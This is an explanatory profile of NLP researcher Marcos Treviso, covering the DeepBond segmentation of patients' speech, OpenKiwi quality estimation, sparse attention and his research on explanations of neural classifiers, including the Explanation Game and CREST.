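# Marcos Treviso: career and research, from the University of São Paulo to the SARDINE lab in Lisbon

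## Who is Marcos Treviso, and how did the career run from Brazil to Lisbon?

Marcos Treviso is a Brazilian computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They are an assistant professor at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST), the engineering school of the University of Lisbon. Most of their research is about neural networks that read or translate text, particularly how to find out why a network gave a particular answer and how to make it more efficient. Both lines of work use sparse attention, a mathematical idea that lets a network ignore much of its input completely.

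Treviso probably became an assistant professor in the Computer Engineering Department at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST) in mid-2025, though older pages still list Treviso as a post-doc. Correia's (2025) invitation of 27 March 2025 to a talk by Treviso, *Pushing the Limits of Sparse Attention*, and IST's notice for the same talk, *Priberam Machine Learning Lunch Seminar*, both describe the speaker as a postdoctoral researcher. By August 2025, Treviso's *Curriculum Vitae* listed the professorship and described the post-doc in the past tense.

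Later documents are consistent with this. The title slide of Treviso's seminar talk *Pushing the Limits of Sparse Attention in LLMs* has "Assist. Professor", and the 2026 doctoral symposium programme of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, lists Treviso as faculty of its Lisbon unit. Treviso's home page, which still read "currently a post-doc researcher" in April 2026, is out of date.

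### Alegrete and São Carlos

Treviso studied computer science from 2012 to 2015 at the Federal University of Pampa (Unipampa), in Brazil's southernmost state, Rio Grande do Sul. They finished first in a class of 50, according to an older version of their CV. In 2014 and 2015 they were also an undergraduate researcher in Alegrete under Fábio Kepler, on scholarships from the research funders CNPq and FAPERGS. They worked on Python modules for mining the Lattes Platform, Brazil's national database of researchers' CVs. Their final-year thesis, which Kepler also supervised, presented two deep neural networks for part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on.

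Treviso then did a master's degree in 2016 and 2017 at the University of São Paulo's Institute of Mathematics and Computer Sciences (ICMC), which is in the smaller inland city of São Carlos, not in the city of São Paulo. Sandra Aluísio supervised the thesis, which was on finding sentence boundaries and disfluencies in transcripts of patients' speech and produced the DeepBond system. In 2018, PROPOR, a conference on the computational processing of Portuguese, awarded it the prize for best master's thesis.

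Treviso's publications page lists six papers from 2017 and 2018, not all of them about patients. One compared Portuguese word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words inside a neural network. Erick Fonseca, who co-wrote that paper, later went to Lisbon too.

### Unbabel and OpenKiwi

The move to Portugal began with an internship at Unbabel from June to September 2018. Unbabel is a translation company founded in Lisbon in 2013, which TransPerfect, a larger language-services firm, bought in August 2025 (TransPerfect, 2025). Treviso's supervisors there were André Martins, who later supervised the doctorate, and Fábio Kepler, the same Kepler as in Alegrete. Judging from the names on the CV, Kepler seems to have been the link between Brazil and Portugal.

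The internship project was OpenKiwi, an open-source tool for quality estimation, which means predicting how good a machine translation is without comparing it to a human reference translation. This matters to a translation company because reference translations exist for test sets but almost never for a customer's new email. If software can identify the translations that are probably fine, human editors can spend their time on the rest.

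OpenKiwi takes a source sentence and its machine translation, labels each translated word OK or BAD, and gives the whole sentence a score that estimates how much of it an editor would have to change. It does this without seeing a corrected version. For example, "I know Ana" might be mistranslated into Portuguese as "Eu sei Ana". Portuguese has separate verbs for knowing a fact and knowing a person, and "sei" is the one for facts. A good quality estimation model would mark "sei" as BAD and the other two words as OK. An editor would replace one word in three, so the correct sentence score is about 0.33.

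OpenKiwi won the best demo paper award at the 2019 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. It was also the basis of Unbabel's winning entry in that year's quality estimation contest at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, where teams compete on shared data. Treviso played a limited part in this work. They were the third of five authors on the tool and the third of eight on the contest entry, and they say that during the internship they "implemented neural networks in OpenKiwi".

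### The doctorate and the Lisbon groups

Treviso started a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at IST in 2019, with Martins as supervisor. Several organisations appear on the papers from then on, and they are easy to confuse:

- Instituto de Telecomunicações is a Portuguese research institute with a site at IST. Many IST academics do their research there, and it was Treviso's employer as a post-doc.
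- SARDINE, short for "Structure AwaRe moDelIng for Natural LanguagE", is Martins's research group. It belongs to both Instituto de Telecomunicações and IST, as SARDINE's *About* page explains.
- DeepSPIN was a project, with a budget and an end date. The European Research Council funded it from 2018 to 2023, Martins coordinated it, and the work took place at Instituto de Telecomunicações and Unbabel. It paid for Treviso's doctorate.

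Martins connects these institutions. The staff list of LUMLIS, the Lisbon unit of ELLIS, once showed him as an associate professor at IST, a researcher at Instituto de Telecomunicações and Unbabel's vice-president of AI research, all at the same time. A doctoral student could therefore see a method from the university used in a company's contest entry within months, as happened with several of Treviso's papers.

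DeepSPIN was mainly about structured prediction, in which a model's output has many interdependent parts, such as a whole translated sentence. *DeepSPIN* (Martins, Peters and colleagues, 2022), a project summary with Treviso among its eight authors, lists the aims as better quality, interpretability and data efficiency, with an emphasis on machine translation and quality estimation. Treviso worked mostly on interpretability. In its results summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, the team credits Treviso and colleagues with the project's line of work on explainability.

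Treviso defended the doctoral thesis *Selective Sparsity for Explainability with Applications to Translation Quality Estimation* in July 2023. It passed with Distinction and Honour, the highest grade the university gives. Treviso's CV lists Martins as the only supervisor, but SARDINE's *Team* page from the doctoral years also lists Mário Figueiredo, an IST professor of machine learning, as co-adviser.

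It is less clear what Treviso did immediately afterwards. In *Contratação de Professor Auxiliar Convidado*, a letter dated 10 July 2023, Batista and Oliveira (2023) asked IST's electrical engineering department to hire Treviso as an invited assistant professor for the 2023/24 teaching year. The letter is only a proposal, and neither version of the CV lists the job, so the letter can't reliably date the professorship. The CV does list a post-doc at Instituto de Telecomunicações in 2024 and 2025, which, according to the home page, was part of UTTER, a European project on transcription and translation. Over the same two years Treviso was an area chair for ACL and its sister conference EMNLP, overseeing the reviewers of a batch of papers, and in 2025 became a senior area chair at ACL.

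Most of Treviso's papers come out of a fairly small circle of people:

| Collaborator | Connection | Work with Treviso |
|---|---|---|
| Fábio Kepler | Supervisor at Unipampa, then at Unbabel | Part-of-speech tagging; OpenKiwi; the WMT19 entry |
| Sandra Aluísio | Master's supervisor | Sentence boundaries and disfluencies in patients' speech |
| Christopher Shulby | Co-author during the master's | Sentence boundaries; Portuguese word embeddings |
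| André Martins | Doctoral supervisor, head of SARDINE | Nearly everything since 2019 |
| Mário Figueiredo | Doctoral co-adviser | Attention over continuous inputs |
| Vlad Niculae | SARDINE post-doc, later at the University of Amsterdam | Attention over continuous inputs; faster sparse attention |
| Nuno Guerreiro | SARDINE doctoral student | Explaining quality estimates; rationales and counterfactual texts |
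| Patrick Fernandes | Doctoral student at IST and Carnegie Mellon | Explanations that teach a second model; predicting which attention weights are zero |
| Ricardo Rei | Co-author on the joint IST and Unbabel contest entries | Quality estimation; explaining translation metrics |
| Hugo Pitorro | Co-author since 2024 | LaTIM, on interpreting Mamba models; faster sparse attention |
| Nuno Gonçalves | Co-author since 2025 | AdaSplash, a fast implementation of sparse attention |

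After the word-embedding paper in Brazil, Fonseca was a post-doc at Instituto de Telecomunicações from 2018 to 2020 and wrote with Treviso again, this time on sparse attention.

### Attention, softmax and α-entmax

Inside a language model, each word of the input is a vector, a list of numbers. (Strictly, models work on tokens, which can be pieces of words.) Attention is the step in which the network gives each input word a weight and combines the words' vectors by those weights. To update one word, the network compares that word's "query" vector with a "key" vector for every word in the input, and each comparison yields a score. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the "values". Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *ADASPLASH-2*, write this for all words at once as

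$$S = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad O = \pi(S)\,V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of each vector, and $\pi$ is the function that turns each row of scores into weights. Treviso's work on sparse attention is largely about the choice of $\pi$.

The usual choice is softmax:

$$\text{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive, so even irrelevant words get a weight above zero. This hardly matters in a ten-word sentence, but in a document of 100,000 words, many tiny weights can add up to a large share of the total. In the seminar slides, Treviso blames softmax for the loss of focus on very long inputs.

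The slides also show where the alternatives come from. Suppose the weights $p$ must be non-negative and sum to one, and the aim is to maximise

$$\sum_i p_i s_i - \Omega(p)$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty for concentrating the weight on few words. With no penalty at all, the top-scoring word takes everything. With $\Omega(p) = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$ the solution is softmax. With $\Omega(p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i^2$ it is sparsemax, which Martins and Ramón Astudillo introduced in 2016. The reason only sparsemax produces zeros lies in how each penalty behaves near zero. The slope of $p \log p$ falls to minus infinity as $p$ approaches zero, so it always pays to give a word at least a sliver of weight. The slope of $\frac{1}{2}p^2$ at zero is just zero, so a word has to earn its first sliver by scoring high enough.

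α-entmax, which Ben Peters, Niculae and Martins proposed in 2019, joins the two into one family. Its weights are

$$p_i = \big[(\alpha-1)s_i - \tau\big]_+^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

The bracket with a plus sign means negative values become zero, and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. As α approaches 1, the function approaches softmax, and at α = 2 it is sparsemax. For any α above 1, a word with $(\alpha-1)s_i \le \tau$ gets a weight of exactly zero.

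If three words have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5, softmax gives them weights of about 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11, so even the low-scoring third word gets some weight. If we assume that sparsemax gives nonzero weight to only the top two, then (1.0 − τ) + (0.8 − τ) = 1, so τ = 0.4 and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The third score is below 0.4, so its weight is 0, as assumed.

With α = 1.5, a common setting in Treviso's papers, the weights are roughly 0.57, 0.43 and 0.00003. If the third word's score were −0.52 instead of −0.5, its weight would be exactly zero.

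Keeping the $k$ highest scores and dropping the others would be a simpler way to get zeros, but Treviso objects in the slides that this is not differentiable, and training a network relies on derivatives. It also fixes the number of surviving words in advance, whereas under α-entmax the number depends on the scores. But τ has no general formula, so a computer has to search for it separately for every row of scores. For years, this made α-entmax slower than softmax in practice.

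### Rationales, faithfulness and plausibility

Exact zeros are also attractive for explaining a model's predictions. A rationale is the part of the input, usually a few words, offered as the reason for a prediction. If a model classes the film review "Slow start, but the acting is superb" as positive, the rationale might be "superb". Softmax gives every word some weight, so picking a rationale means choosing a cut-off by hand. With α-entmax, some words get zero weight, and the remaining words are a candidate rationale.

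Whether the candidate is any good depends on its purpose. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how closely it matches what people would mark as the reason. An explanation can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose a model has learned from its training data that reviews mentioning a certain director are nearly always positive, and it classifies them by the director's name alone. "Superb" would then be a plausible but unfaithful rationale. The director's name would be faithful, but most readers would find it a strange reason to call a review positive. Someone checking the model for faults needs the faithful rationale, but a test that only compares rationales with human markings will give the plausible one a higher score.

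Sparse attention does not guarantee faithfulness either. When a word's weight is zero, its vector contributes nothing to that weighted average. But a modern network stacks many attention steps, and by the later ones each word's vector already carries information from its neighbours. A word can therefore have zero weight at the last step and still have influenced the prediction through the words around it.

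## How did Treviso's São Paulo work find sentences in patients' speech?

Treviso's master's project with Sandra Aluísio preceded his work on explanations and sparse attention and had a more practical aim. In many dementia tests, a person tells a story from a picture book or retells one they have just heard. A clinician then counts the story elements the person included. This takes time and depends partly on the clinician's judgement, so researchers have tried to automate it. Software could also measure other properties of the speech, such as grammatical complexity.

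Speech has no full stops, so a transcript is one long string of words, but parsers (which work out grammatical structure) and part-of-speech taggers need one sentence at a time. Casanova, Treviso and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Sentence Segmentation in Different Datasets of Neuropsychological Language Tests*, give an example from a story about a lost wallet: "voltou para casa chegando em casa toca o telefone era uma garotinha" ("went back home getting home the phone rings it was a little girl"). The human annotators ended a sentence after the first "casa" and another after "telefone". The second "casa" is in the middle of a sentence, so a program can't find the boundaries just by learning a list of words that end sentences.

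Treviso, Shulby and Aluísio (2016) introduced DeepBond, a system that restores sentence boundaries to transcripts, in *Sentence Segmentation in Narrative Transcripts from Neuropsychological Tests*. EACL, the European counterpart of the ACL conference, published the paper in April 2017.

### How DeepBond works

For each word, DeepBond estimates the probability that a sentence ends right after it. It uses two neural networks of the same design, one for the words and one for the sound.

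The lexical network represents each word by 60 numbers. Fifty are a word embedding learned from 240 million tokens of Portuguese Wikipedia and news text, and the other ten encode the word's part of speech.

The prosodic network (prosody is the rhythm and melody of speech) uses 13 numbers per word. Twelve are the pitch, intensity and duration of four vowels: the first and the last three. Portuguese usually stresses the second-to-last vowel, but some words stress the last or, like "helicóptero", the third-to-last. The thirteenth number is the length of the pause after the word.

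Each network then has four steps:

1. A convolutional layer slides a window along the transcript and computes new features from each group of neighbouring words. The window is seven words wide in the lexical network and five in the prosodic one.
2. A max-pooling layer takes three neighbouring positions at a time and keeps the largest value of each feature.
3. A bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network) goes through the result once forwards and once backwards, and adds the two outputs together. An LSTM carries a memory from one word to the next, so a question word such as "quem" ("who") can still affect a decision many words later.
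4. A softmax layer turns the output for each word into two probabilities, one for a boundary and one for no boundary.

Finally, DeepBond mixes the probabilities from the two networks:

$$P(y \mid w) = \alpha \cdot P_{\text{lexical}}(y \mid w) + (1-\alpha) \cdot P_{\text{prosodic}}(y \mid w)$$

Here $w$ is the word and $y$ is the label, boundary or no boundary. The mixing weight α is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the α in α-entmax. The best results came from α = 0.6, which gives the words slightly more weight than the sound. For example, if the lexical network gives a boundary a probability of 0.7 and the prosodic network gives it 0.3, the mix is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so DeepBond inserts a boundary. Because the networks are separate, the lexical one can train on text that has no audio.

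Boundaries are rare, which makes training harder. The main dataset has 23,807 words and 1,843 sentences, so a program that never inserted a boundary would be right about 92% of the words and completely useless. Treviso and colleagues therefore gave each class $\ell$ (boundary or non-boundary) its own weight in the training objective:

$$cw_\ell = \frac{|y|}{2 \cdot |y = \ell|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of words and $|y = \ell|$ is the number of words in that class. Over the whole dataset, this gives 23,807 / (2 × 1,843) ≈ 6.46 for a boundary and 23,807 / (2 × 21,964) ≈ 0.54 for a non-boundary. The same error therefore costs about 12 times as much on a boundary word as on any other word. The formula makes the two classes count equally in total, since 1,843 × 6.46 and 21,964 × 0.54 are both about 11,900.

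For the same reason, the team measured success by F1 on boundaries alone. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of inserted boundaries that are right) and recall (the share of true boundaries that the system finds).

### Results on the Cinderella stories

In the main dataset, 60 people tell the story of Cinderella from a picture book. Twenty were healthy older people, 20 had mild cognitive impairment (a decline that can precede Alzheimer's disease) and 20 had Alzheimer's. The team used the Alzheimer's narratives only to train the lexical network. They worked from manual transcripts, but removed the capital letters and left in all the hesitations to imitate the output of a very good speech recogniser.

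DeepBond reached an F1 of 0.74 on the healthy group and 0.70 on the group with mild cognitive impairment. For comparison, Treviso and colleagues reimplemented a method that Kathleen Fraser and colleagues had published in 2015 for people with aphasia, a language disorder. That method uses a conditional random field (CRF), which labels a whole sequence of words jointly, and it scored 0.55 and 0.53 on the same two groups. On the healthy group, the CRF was about as precise as DeepBond (0.70 against 0.72), but it found only 45% of the true boundaries, while DeepBond found 76%.

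The team also tested parts of the network separately. Without the LSTM, the convolutional network still scored 0.71 and 0.67, so most of the performance came from nearby words. The LSTM without the convolution scored only 0.39 and 0.37, which the team attributed to having too little data for such a large model.

I would not read much into small differences between these scores.

The team used five-fold cross-validation, training on most of the narratives and testing on the rest each time, so each test probably covered only about four people. They also chose the values of α and the learning rate that scored best, and they describe no separate data for this, so the scores are probably a little too high. That could hardly explain a gap of almost 0.2 over the CRF, though. Human annotators don't fully agree on the boundaries either, and Casanova and colleagues put their chance-corrected agreement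 on the Cinderella stories at 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

Prosody turned out to matter much less than one might expect. The team ran the same tests on recordings of people reading articles of Brazil's 1988 constitution aloud, and the contrast is large:

| Input to DeepBond | F1, healthy | F1, mild cognitive impairment | F1, Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosody only | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Embeddings only | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
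| Embeddings and parts of speech | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Everything | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Adding prosody to the embeddings and parts of speech raised F1 by 0.11 on the Constitution, but by only 0.03 and 0.01 on the clinical recordings. Audio quality may be part of the reason, since speech experts recorded the Constitution in a studio. Another likely reason is that older people often pause to search for a word, so even a long pause may not mean a sentence has ended.

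DeepBond's performance on new material varied widely. When Treviso and colleagues trained it on the Constitution and tested it on Cinderella, F1 fell to 0.23 for the healthy group and 0.22 for the group with mild cognitive impairment. Marking every word as a boundary would have scored 0.13 and 0.14. F1 was much higher, at 0.66 and 0.64, when they trained it on Cinderella and tested it on the Dog Story, in which people describe seven pictures of a boy who hides a stray dog. But this test had only ten narratives, six from healthy people and four from people with mild cognitive impairment.

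### Better embeddings and disfluencies

If prosody adds so little, better word embeddings might make up for leaving it out. Treviso, Shulby and Aluísio (2017), in *Evaluating Word Embeddings for Sentence Boundary Detection in Speech Transcripts*, tested this with the lexical network alone. They compared three ways of making embeddings:

- Word2vec learns from which words occur near each other, ignoring their order.
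- Wang2vec is a modification of Word2vec that takes word order into account, which should help with syntax.
- FastText also uses the pieces of letters inside each word. The team thought this might help with patients' speech, which has many mispronounced or unknown words.

The best scores were 0.76 for healthy people, 0.74 for people with mild cognitive impairment and 0.66 for people with Alzheimer's, a group the first paper had not tested. The first two are slightly higher than the original DeepBond's scores with prosody, but they are the best of 24 combinations of method, training strategy and embedding size, so some of the gain could be luck. No method was best overall, and FastText had no clear advantage on impaired speech. On the Constitution, text alone reached only 0.62, so prosody was still useful for read speech.

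This paper also counts 2,066 sentences, not 1,843, in the same 23,807 words, which would make the class weights about 5.76 and 0.55.

Cleaning up a transcript also involves finding disfluencies, such as filled pauses ("ahm"), repeated words and false starts, which are common in spontaneous speech and can confuse a parser. Treviso and Aluísio (2018), in *Sentence Segmentation and Disfluency Detection in Narrative Transcripts from Neuropsychological Tests*, added a method for detecting them, with results they describe as similar to those of related work on English. Treviso's prize-winning master's thesis covered both sentence segmentation and disfluency detection.

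For a clinic, it matters more whether automatic clean-up changes the measurements that come afterwards. Treviso, Aluísio and their colleagues checked this using nine measures of syntax, such as words per sentence and clauses per sentence, from Coh-Metrix-Dementia, a tool that computes 73 measures from a transcript. In one experiment, people removed the disfluencies by hand and DeepBond only placed the sentence boundaries. One measure, the number of modifiers per noun phrase, differed significantly from its value under manual segmentation, and only for people with mild cognitive impairment. When disfluency removal was also automated, three of the nine measures differed for that group.

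They took this as a sign that the method is good enough to prepare transcripts for other tools. That seems somewhat generous, since three out of nine is a third of the measures, and with so few narratives a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. In the experiment with hand-removed disfluencies, one measure of grammatical complexity separated healthy people from people with mild cognitive impairment under automatic segmentation, but not under manual segmentation. This could be chance or a product of DeepBond's errors. Either way, these experiments test whether DeepBond preserves the measurements, and don't show that it improves diagnosis.

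### Does it work on other tests?

As a master's student, Treviso worked with Edresson Casanova on a much harder test of DeepBond, which was published in 2020. Casanova and colleagues trained the original network on all the Cinderella narratives and tested it on three other datasets. Average F1 was 0.57 on the Dog Story, 0.55 on the Wallet Story and 0.64 on the Lucia Story. People retell the Wallet and Lucia stories from memory after hearing them.

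The 2020 experiments used 106 Dog Story narratives instead of ten, and the earlier scores of 0.66 and 0.64 look too high in comparison. They also left out prosody, as Treviso notes in *Deep neural approach to Boundary and Disfluency Detection*, the public repository for DeepBond's code. Leaving it out probably doesn't explain much of the drop, because prosody had a weight of only 0.2 in the earlier Dog Story test.

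Many of the errors involved linking words such as "aí" and "daí" (both roughly "then"), which often start a new sentence in spoken Brazilian Portuguese. In one Dog Story narrative, the network joined the first five sentences into one.

Casanova and colleagues then tried three changes to the network:

- adding a CRF at the end, which can learn that some sequences of labels are very unlikely, such as three boundaries in a row;
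- adding self-attention, so that the network can use distant words directly;
- replacing the LSTM with a quasi-recurrent layer, which has fewer parameters and so might need less data.

They trained more than 200 versions and compared 12 of them in detail. The original network averaged 0.79 when tested on the same kinds of stories it had trained on. The best new one, a recurrent network with attention and a CRF but no convolution, averaged 0.81. They concluded that new architectures would not do better. A plain recurrent network also reached 0.79, whereas the LSTM alone had scored below 0.4 in the first paper. The improvement apparently came from more data and different training settings.

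More varied training data helped more than the new designs. When the team trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, the best general-purpose model averaged 0.66, up from 0.59 for the original network trained on Cinderella alone.

The type of test used for training also mattered. The network with attention and a CRF scored 0.70 on picture stories and 0.67 on retellings after training on picture stories. After training on retellings, it scored 0.81 on retellings but only 0.50 on picture stories. The team concluded that picture stories contain the linguistic features of retellings, but not the other way round. Another possible explanation is that the picture-story data had about three times as many sentences. The pattern also did not hold for the plain recurrent network, which scored 0.67 on picture stories after training only on retellings.

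All of these experiments used manual transcripts. A fully automatic test would need a speech recogniser, whose errors could make the sentence boundaries harder to find. Both the first DeepBond paper and the 2020 study left such a test for future work.

### What happened to the method and the data

The four datasets from the 2020 study are public. Treviso's repository contains the DeepBond code, under the MIT licence, and links to the corpus, the embeddings and the prosodic data for the healthy and mildly impaired groups.

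Several of Treviso's former co-authors have continued to work on related problems, but it is unclear whether any of this later work uses DeepBond. Aluísio worked with Craveiro, Svartman and colleagues on dividing spontaneous speech into prosodic units rather than sentences (*Simple and fast automatic prosodic segmentation of brazilian portuguese spontaneous speech*, 2024). Aluísio and Casanova also worked with Galdino, Leal and colleagues on how this kind of segmentation affects computer-generated speech (*The Impact of Prosodic Segmentation on Speech Synthesis of Spontaneous Speech*, 2026).

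Lilian Hübner, whose team collected the Dog Story and Lucia Story recordings, has kept her research closer to clinical practice. *Segmentação Automática de Áudios na Entrevista de Pacientes*, which she wrote with Amaral, Dopke and colleagues, proposes a way to separate the interviewer's speech from the patient's in recordings of Alzheimer's tests. A fully automatic system would have to do this before it could find the patient's sentences.

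## What did Treviso's doctoral research find about explaining language models?

When Treviso started the doctorate in 2019, researchers often explained a network's prediction by pointing to the words with the highest attention weights. Several new papers argued that this was a mistake, but researchers had no agreed way to settle the question. *Selective Sparsity for Explainability with Applications to Translation Quality Estimation* (Treviso, 2023) judges an explanation by how well it lets someone predict what the model will do, a property called simulability. Its main claim is that simulability is useful for both testing and training explanations, and that sparsity makes networks easier to explain.

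This rests on the view that explaining is a form of communication. Treviso argues that comparing rationales with human markings gives a limited picture, as do the usual proxies for faithfulness, such as deleting words and seeing how the prediction changes. Neither measures whether a person understands the model after reading the explanation. Treviso also prefers short explanations, and thinks that including every word that supports the prediction, as some researchers want, can overload the reader. He cites Tim Miller's point that people usually give only the causes they find most relevant.

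Treviso acknowledges several limits in the thesis. There is no theory of when training for simulability produces real explanations rather than tricks. The method for writing counterfactual texts doesn't extend easily to translation quality, because spoiling a good translation is much easier than repairing a bad one. Sparse attention was still slower in practice than other efficient methods. Nearly all the techniques need access to the model's internals.

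### The Explanation Game

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, turned the idea of communication into a test with three players. A classifier labels a text. An explainer, which can see the text and the label, passes on a few words from it, in no particular order. A layperson sees only those words and guesses the classifier's label. The score is the communication success rate, the share of the $N$ test texts on which the guess matches:

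$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\,C(x_n) = L(m_n)\,\big]$$

Here $C(x_n)$ is the classifier's label for text $x_n$, $L(m_n)$ is the layperson's guess from the message $m_n$, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The formula does not use the true label. If the classifier wrongly labels "Slow start, but the acting is superb" negative, a good explainer passes on "slow", and the layperson succeeds by also guessing "negative".

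The machine layperson was a simple linear model. This was deliberate, since a more powerful one might guess well even from bad explanations. The classifiers were recurrent networks with attention, and the explainers chose words in different ways:

- The gradient explainer multiplied each word's vector by the gradient, which measures how the prediction responds to small changes in that vector, and took the words with the largest results.
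- The erasure explainer took the word with the most attention, blanked it out, ran the classifier again and repeated this until it had enough words.
- The softmax attention explainer took a fixed number of words with the highest weights.
- The sparse attention explainers used classifiers with 1.5-entmax or sparsemax and took every word with a nonzero weight.

On four text classification datasets and SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, softmax attention beat gradients by about 1 to 10 percentage points. It also beat erasure on all five, but by less than a point on three of them. Erasure used attention to choose which word to blank out, so the two methods are not fully independent.

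Treviso and Martins then repeated the test with people as the layperson. Two annotators guessed the labels of 200 film reviews from IMDB and 200 examples from SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. For SNLI, the layperson saw the whole second sentence plus selected words from the first. The table gives success rates on these samples, in per cent:

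| Explainer | Average words sent, IMDB | Machine, IMDB | People, IMDB | Machine, SNLI | People, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5.0 | 84.5 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 65.8 |
| Erasure | 5.0 | 94.0 | 89.3 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| Softmax attention | 5.0 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| 1.5-entmax, nonzero words | 27.2 | 92.5 | 86.5 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Sparsemax, nonzero words | 12.8 | 92.5 | 87.8 | 82.0 | 72.3 |
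| Explainer trained with the layperson | 2.7 | 98.5 | 96.8 | 93.5 | 58.0 |

Each task used only 200 texts, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the 16-point gap between gradients and attention on film reviews is too large to be due to chance.

The case for sparse attention is weaker. Success rates are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier, and the gradient and erasure explainers ran only on the softmax classifier. A fairer comparison is between all the words that a sparse classifier gives nonzero attention and a fixed number of its top words. On the full IMDB test, using all the nonzero-attention words scored slightly lower than using the fixed number. With 1.5-entmax the scores were 92.6% and 93.3%, and with sparsemax they were 93.2% and 93.3%. Sparse attention still needs no hand-picked cut-off. It was also much easier to train than older rationale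 models that pick words by random sampling, and it did about as well as the better of the two the paper tested.

On IMDB, the success rate rose at first and then fell as messages included more words. This makes sense because a message containing the whole review gives no information about which parts influenced the classifier.

The gap between attention and gradients was widest in machine translation. The layperson predicted a translation system's next German word from the German words so far and a few English source words. It was right 22% of the time with no source words, 35% with one source word chosen by gradients, and 63% with one chosen by softmax attention.

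### Do attention weights reflect the model's reasons?

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights often don't explain a model's predictions. They found that the weights correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of removing words, and they could easily find very different weights that led to the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter examined these arguments and concluded that attention can give plausible explanations, but not always faithful ones.

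Treviso and Martins accept the criticism for softmax, where picking the top words is a step added after the classifier finishes. They reply that sparse attention builds the selection into the classifier, so the mechanism that explains the decision also shapes it. In the thesis, Treviso adds that there is no reason to expect different explanation methods to agree, because none of them gives the true answer.

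The second point seems right, but the first is only partly right, because in recurrent networks too a word with zero weight can still affect the result through its neighbours. A high success rate does not prove faithfulness either. If a model classified reviews by the director's name, an explainer that passed on "superb" whenever the model predicted "positive" would have a very high success rate but hide the real reason.

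### Can the explainer and layperson cheat?

The risk is greater when the explainer and layperson train together to maximise their success. They could settle on a code in which "the" means positive and "of" means negative, and score 100% while explaining nothing. Treviso and Martins took three precautions:

- They banned very common words such as "the" from the messages.
- They hid the classifier's label from the explainer most of the time. By the end of training, it saw the label in only 20% of cases.
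- They added a penalty that pushed the explainer to reconstruct the classifier's internal representation of the text, so that it had to take account of how the classifier worked.

People then served as a check, since they don't know any code shared by the machines. The check went very well on film reviews, where people who saw fewer than three words on average matched the classifier 96.8% of the time. They matched the true label only 89.3% of the time, so they were apparently picking up some of the classifier's mistakes too.

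On SNLI, the machine layperson reached 93.5% and people reached 58.0%, the worst human result in the table. Treviso and Martins concluded that this task needs more sophisticated explainers. The large gap also suggests that the explainer and the machine layperson shared a private code despite the precautions. In the thesis, Treviso acknowledges that direct training for simulability sometimes produced explainers that sent only punctuation or very common words.

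Treviso suggests that a theory of the problem could start from V-information, a version of information theory for readers with limited abilities. In classical information theory, processing a text can never add information about the answer, but it can for a limited reader because it may put information into a form the reader can use. The explainer would be the processing step, and the layperson would be the limited reader.

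### CREST

A rationale shows which words mattered, but not what would have changed the prediction. A counterfactual does this by rewriting the text so that it gets a different label. Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, combined the two:

1. A rationale model marks the words that support the current label, up to a fixed share of the text. In "Slow start, but the acting is superb", it might mark "superb".
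2. CREST blanks out those words and puts the opposite label, "negative", in front of the text.
3. An editor, a small T5 language model, fills the gaps to suit the new label, perhaps with "wooden". It learned to do this by restoring blanked-out words in texts with their correct labels.
4. A new rationale model trains on both the original and the rewritten text.

The training objective for the last step is

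$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_f + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_c + \lambda\big(\lVert z - z^*\rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde z - \tilde z^*\rVert^2\big)$$

The losses $\mathcal{L}_f$ and $\mathcal{L}_c$ penalise wrong labels on the original text and the counterfactual, respectively. $z$ is the new model's rationale for the original text, and $z^*$ is the rationale from step 1. $\tilde z$ is the new model's rationale for the counterfactual, and $\tilde z^*$ marks the words that the editor changed. The model therefore learns to highlight the places where the two texts differ. The weights α (unrelated to α-entmax) and λ control how much the counterfactuals affect training.

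The main rival was MiCE, an earlier method that chooses words by gradients and then searches for the smallest edit that changes the label. On IMDB the results were:

| Method | Valid, % | Perplexity | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewriting | 93.4 | 72.9 | 0.14 |
| MiCE, smallest edit | 72.1 | 76.7 | 0.20 |
| MiCE, 30% of words | 76.8 | 79.4 | 0.39 |
| MiCE, 50% of words | 83.2 | 89.9 | 0.65 |
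| CREST, 30% of words | 75.8 | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| CREST, 50% of words | 93.2 | 50.7 | 0.66 |

A counterfactual is valid if a separate classifier gives it the intended label. Perplexity measures how poorly the language model GPT-2 predicts the text, so a lower score usually means more fluent text. Edit distance is 0 for an unchanged text.

CREST matched the validity of human rewrites, but only by changing far more of the review than people did. Its low perplexity is also a little misleading, because people in a small study, with two raters per dataset and 50 examples each, found the human rewrites more natural than CREST's. They did find CREST's more natural than MiCE's. On SNLI, MiCE had slightly higher validity than CREST when both changed half the words (84.5% against 81.2%).

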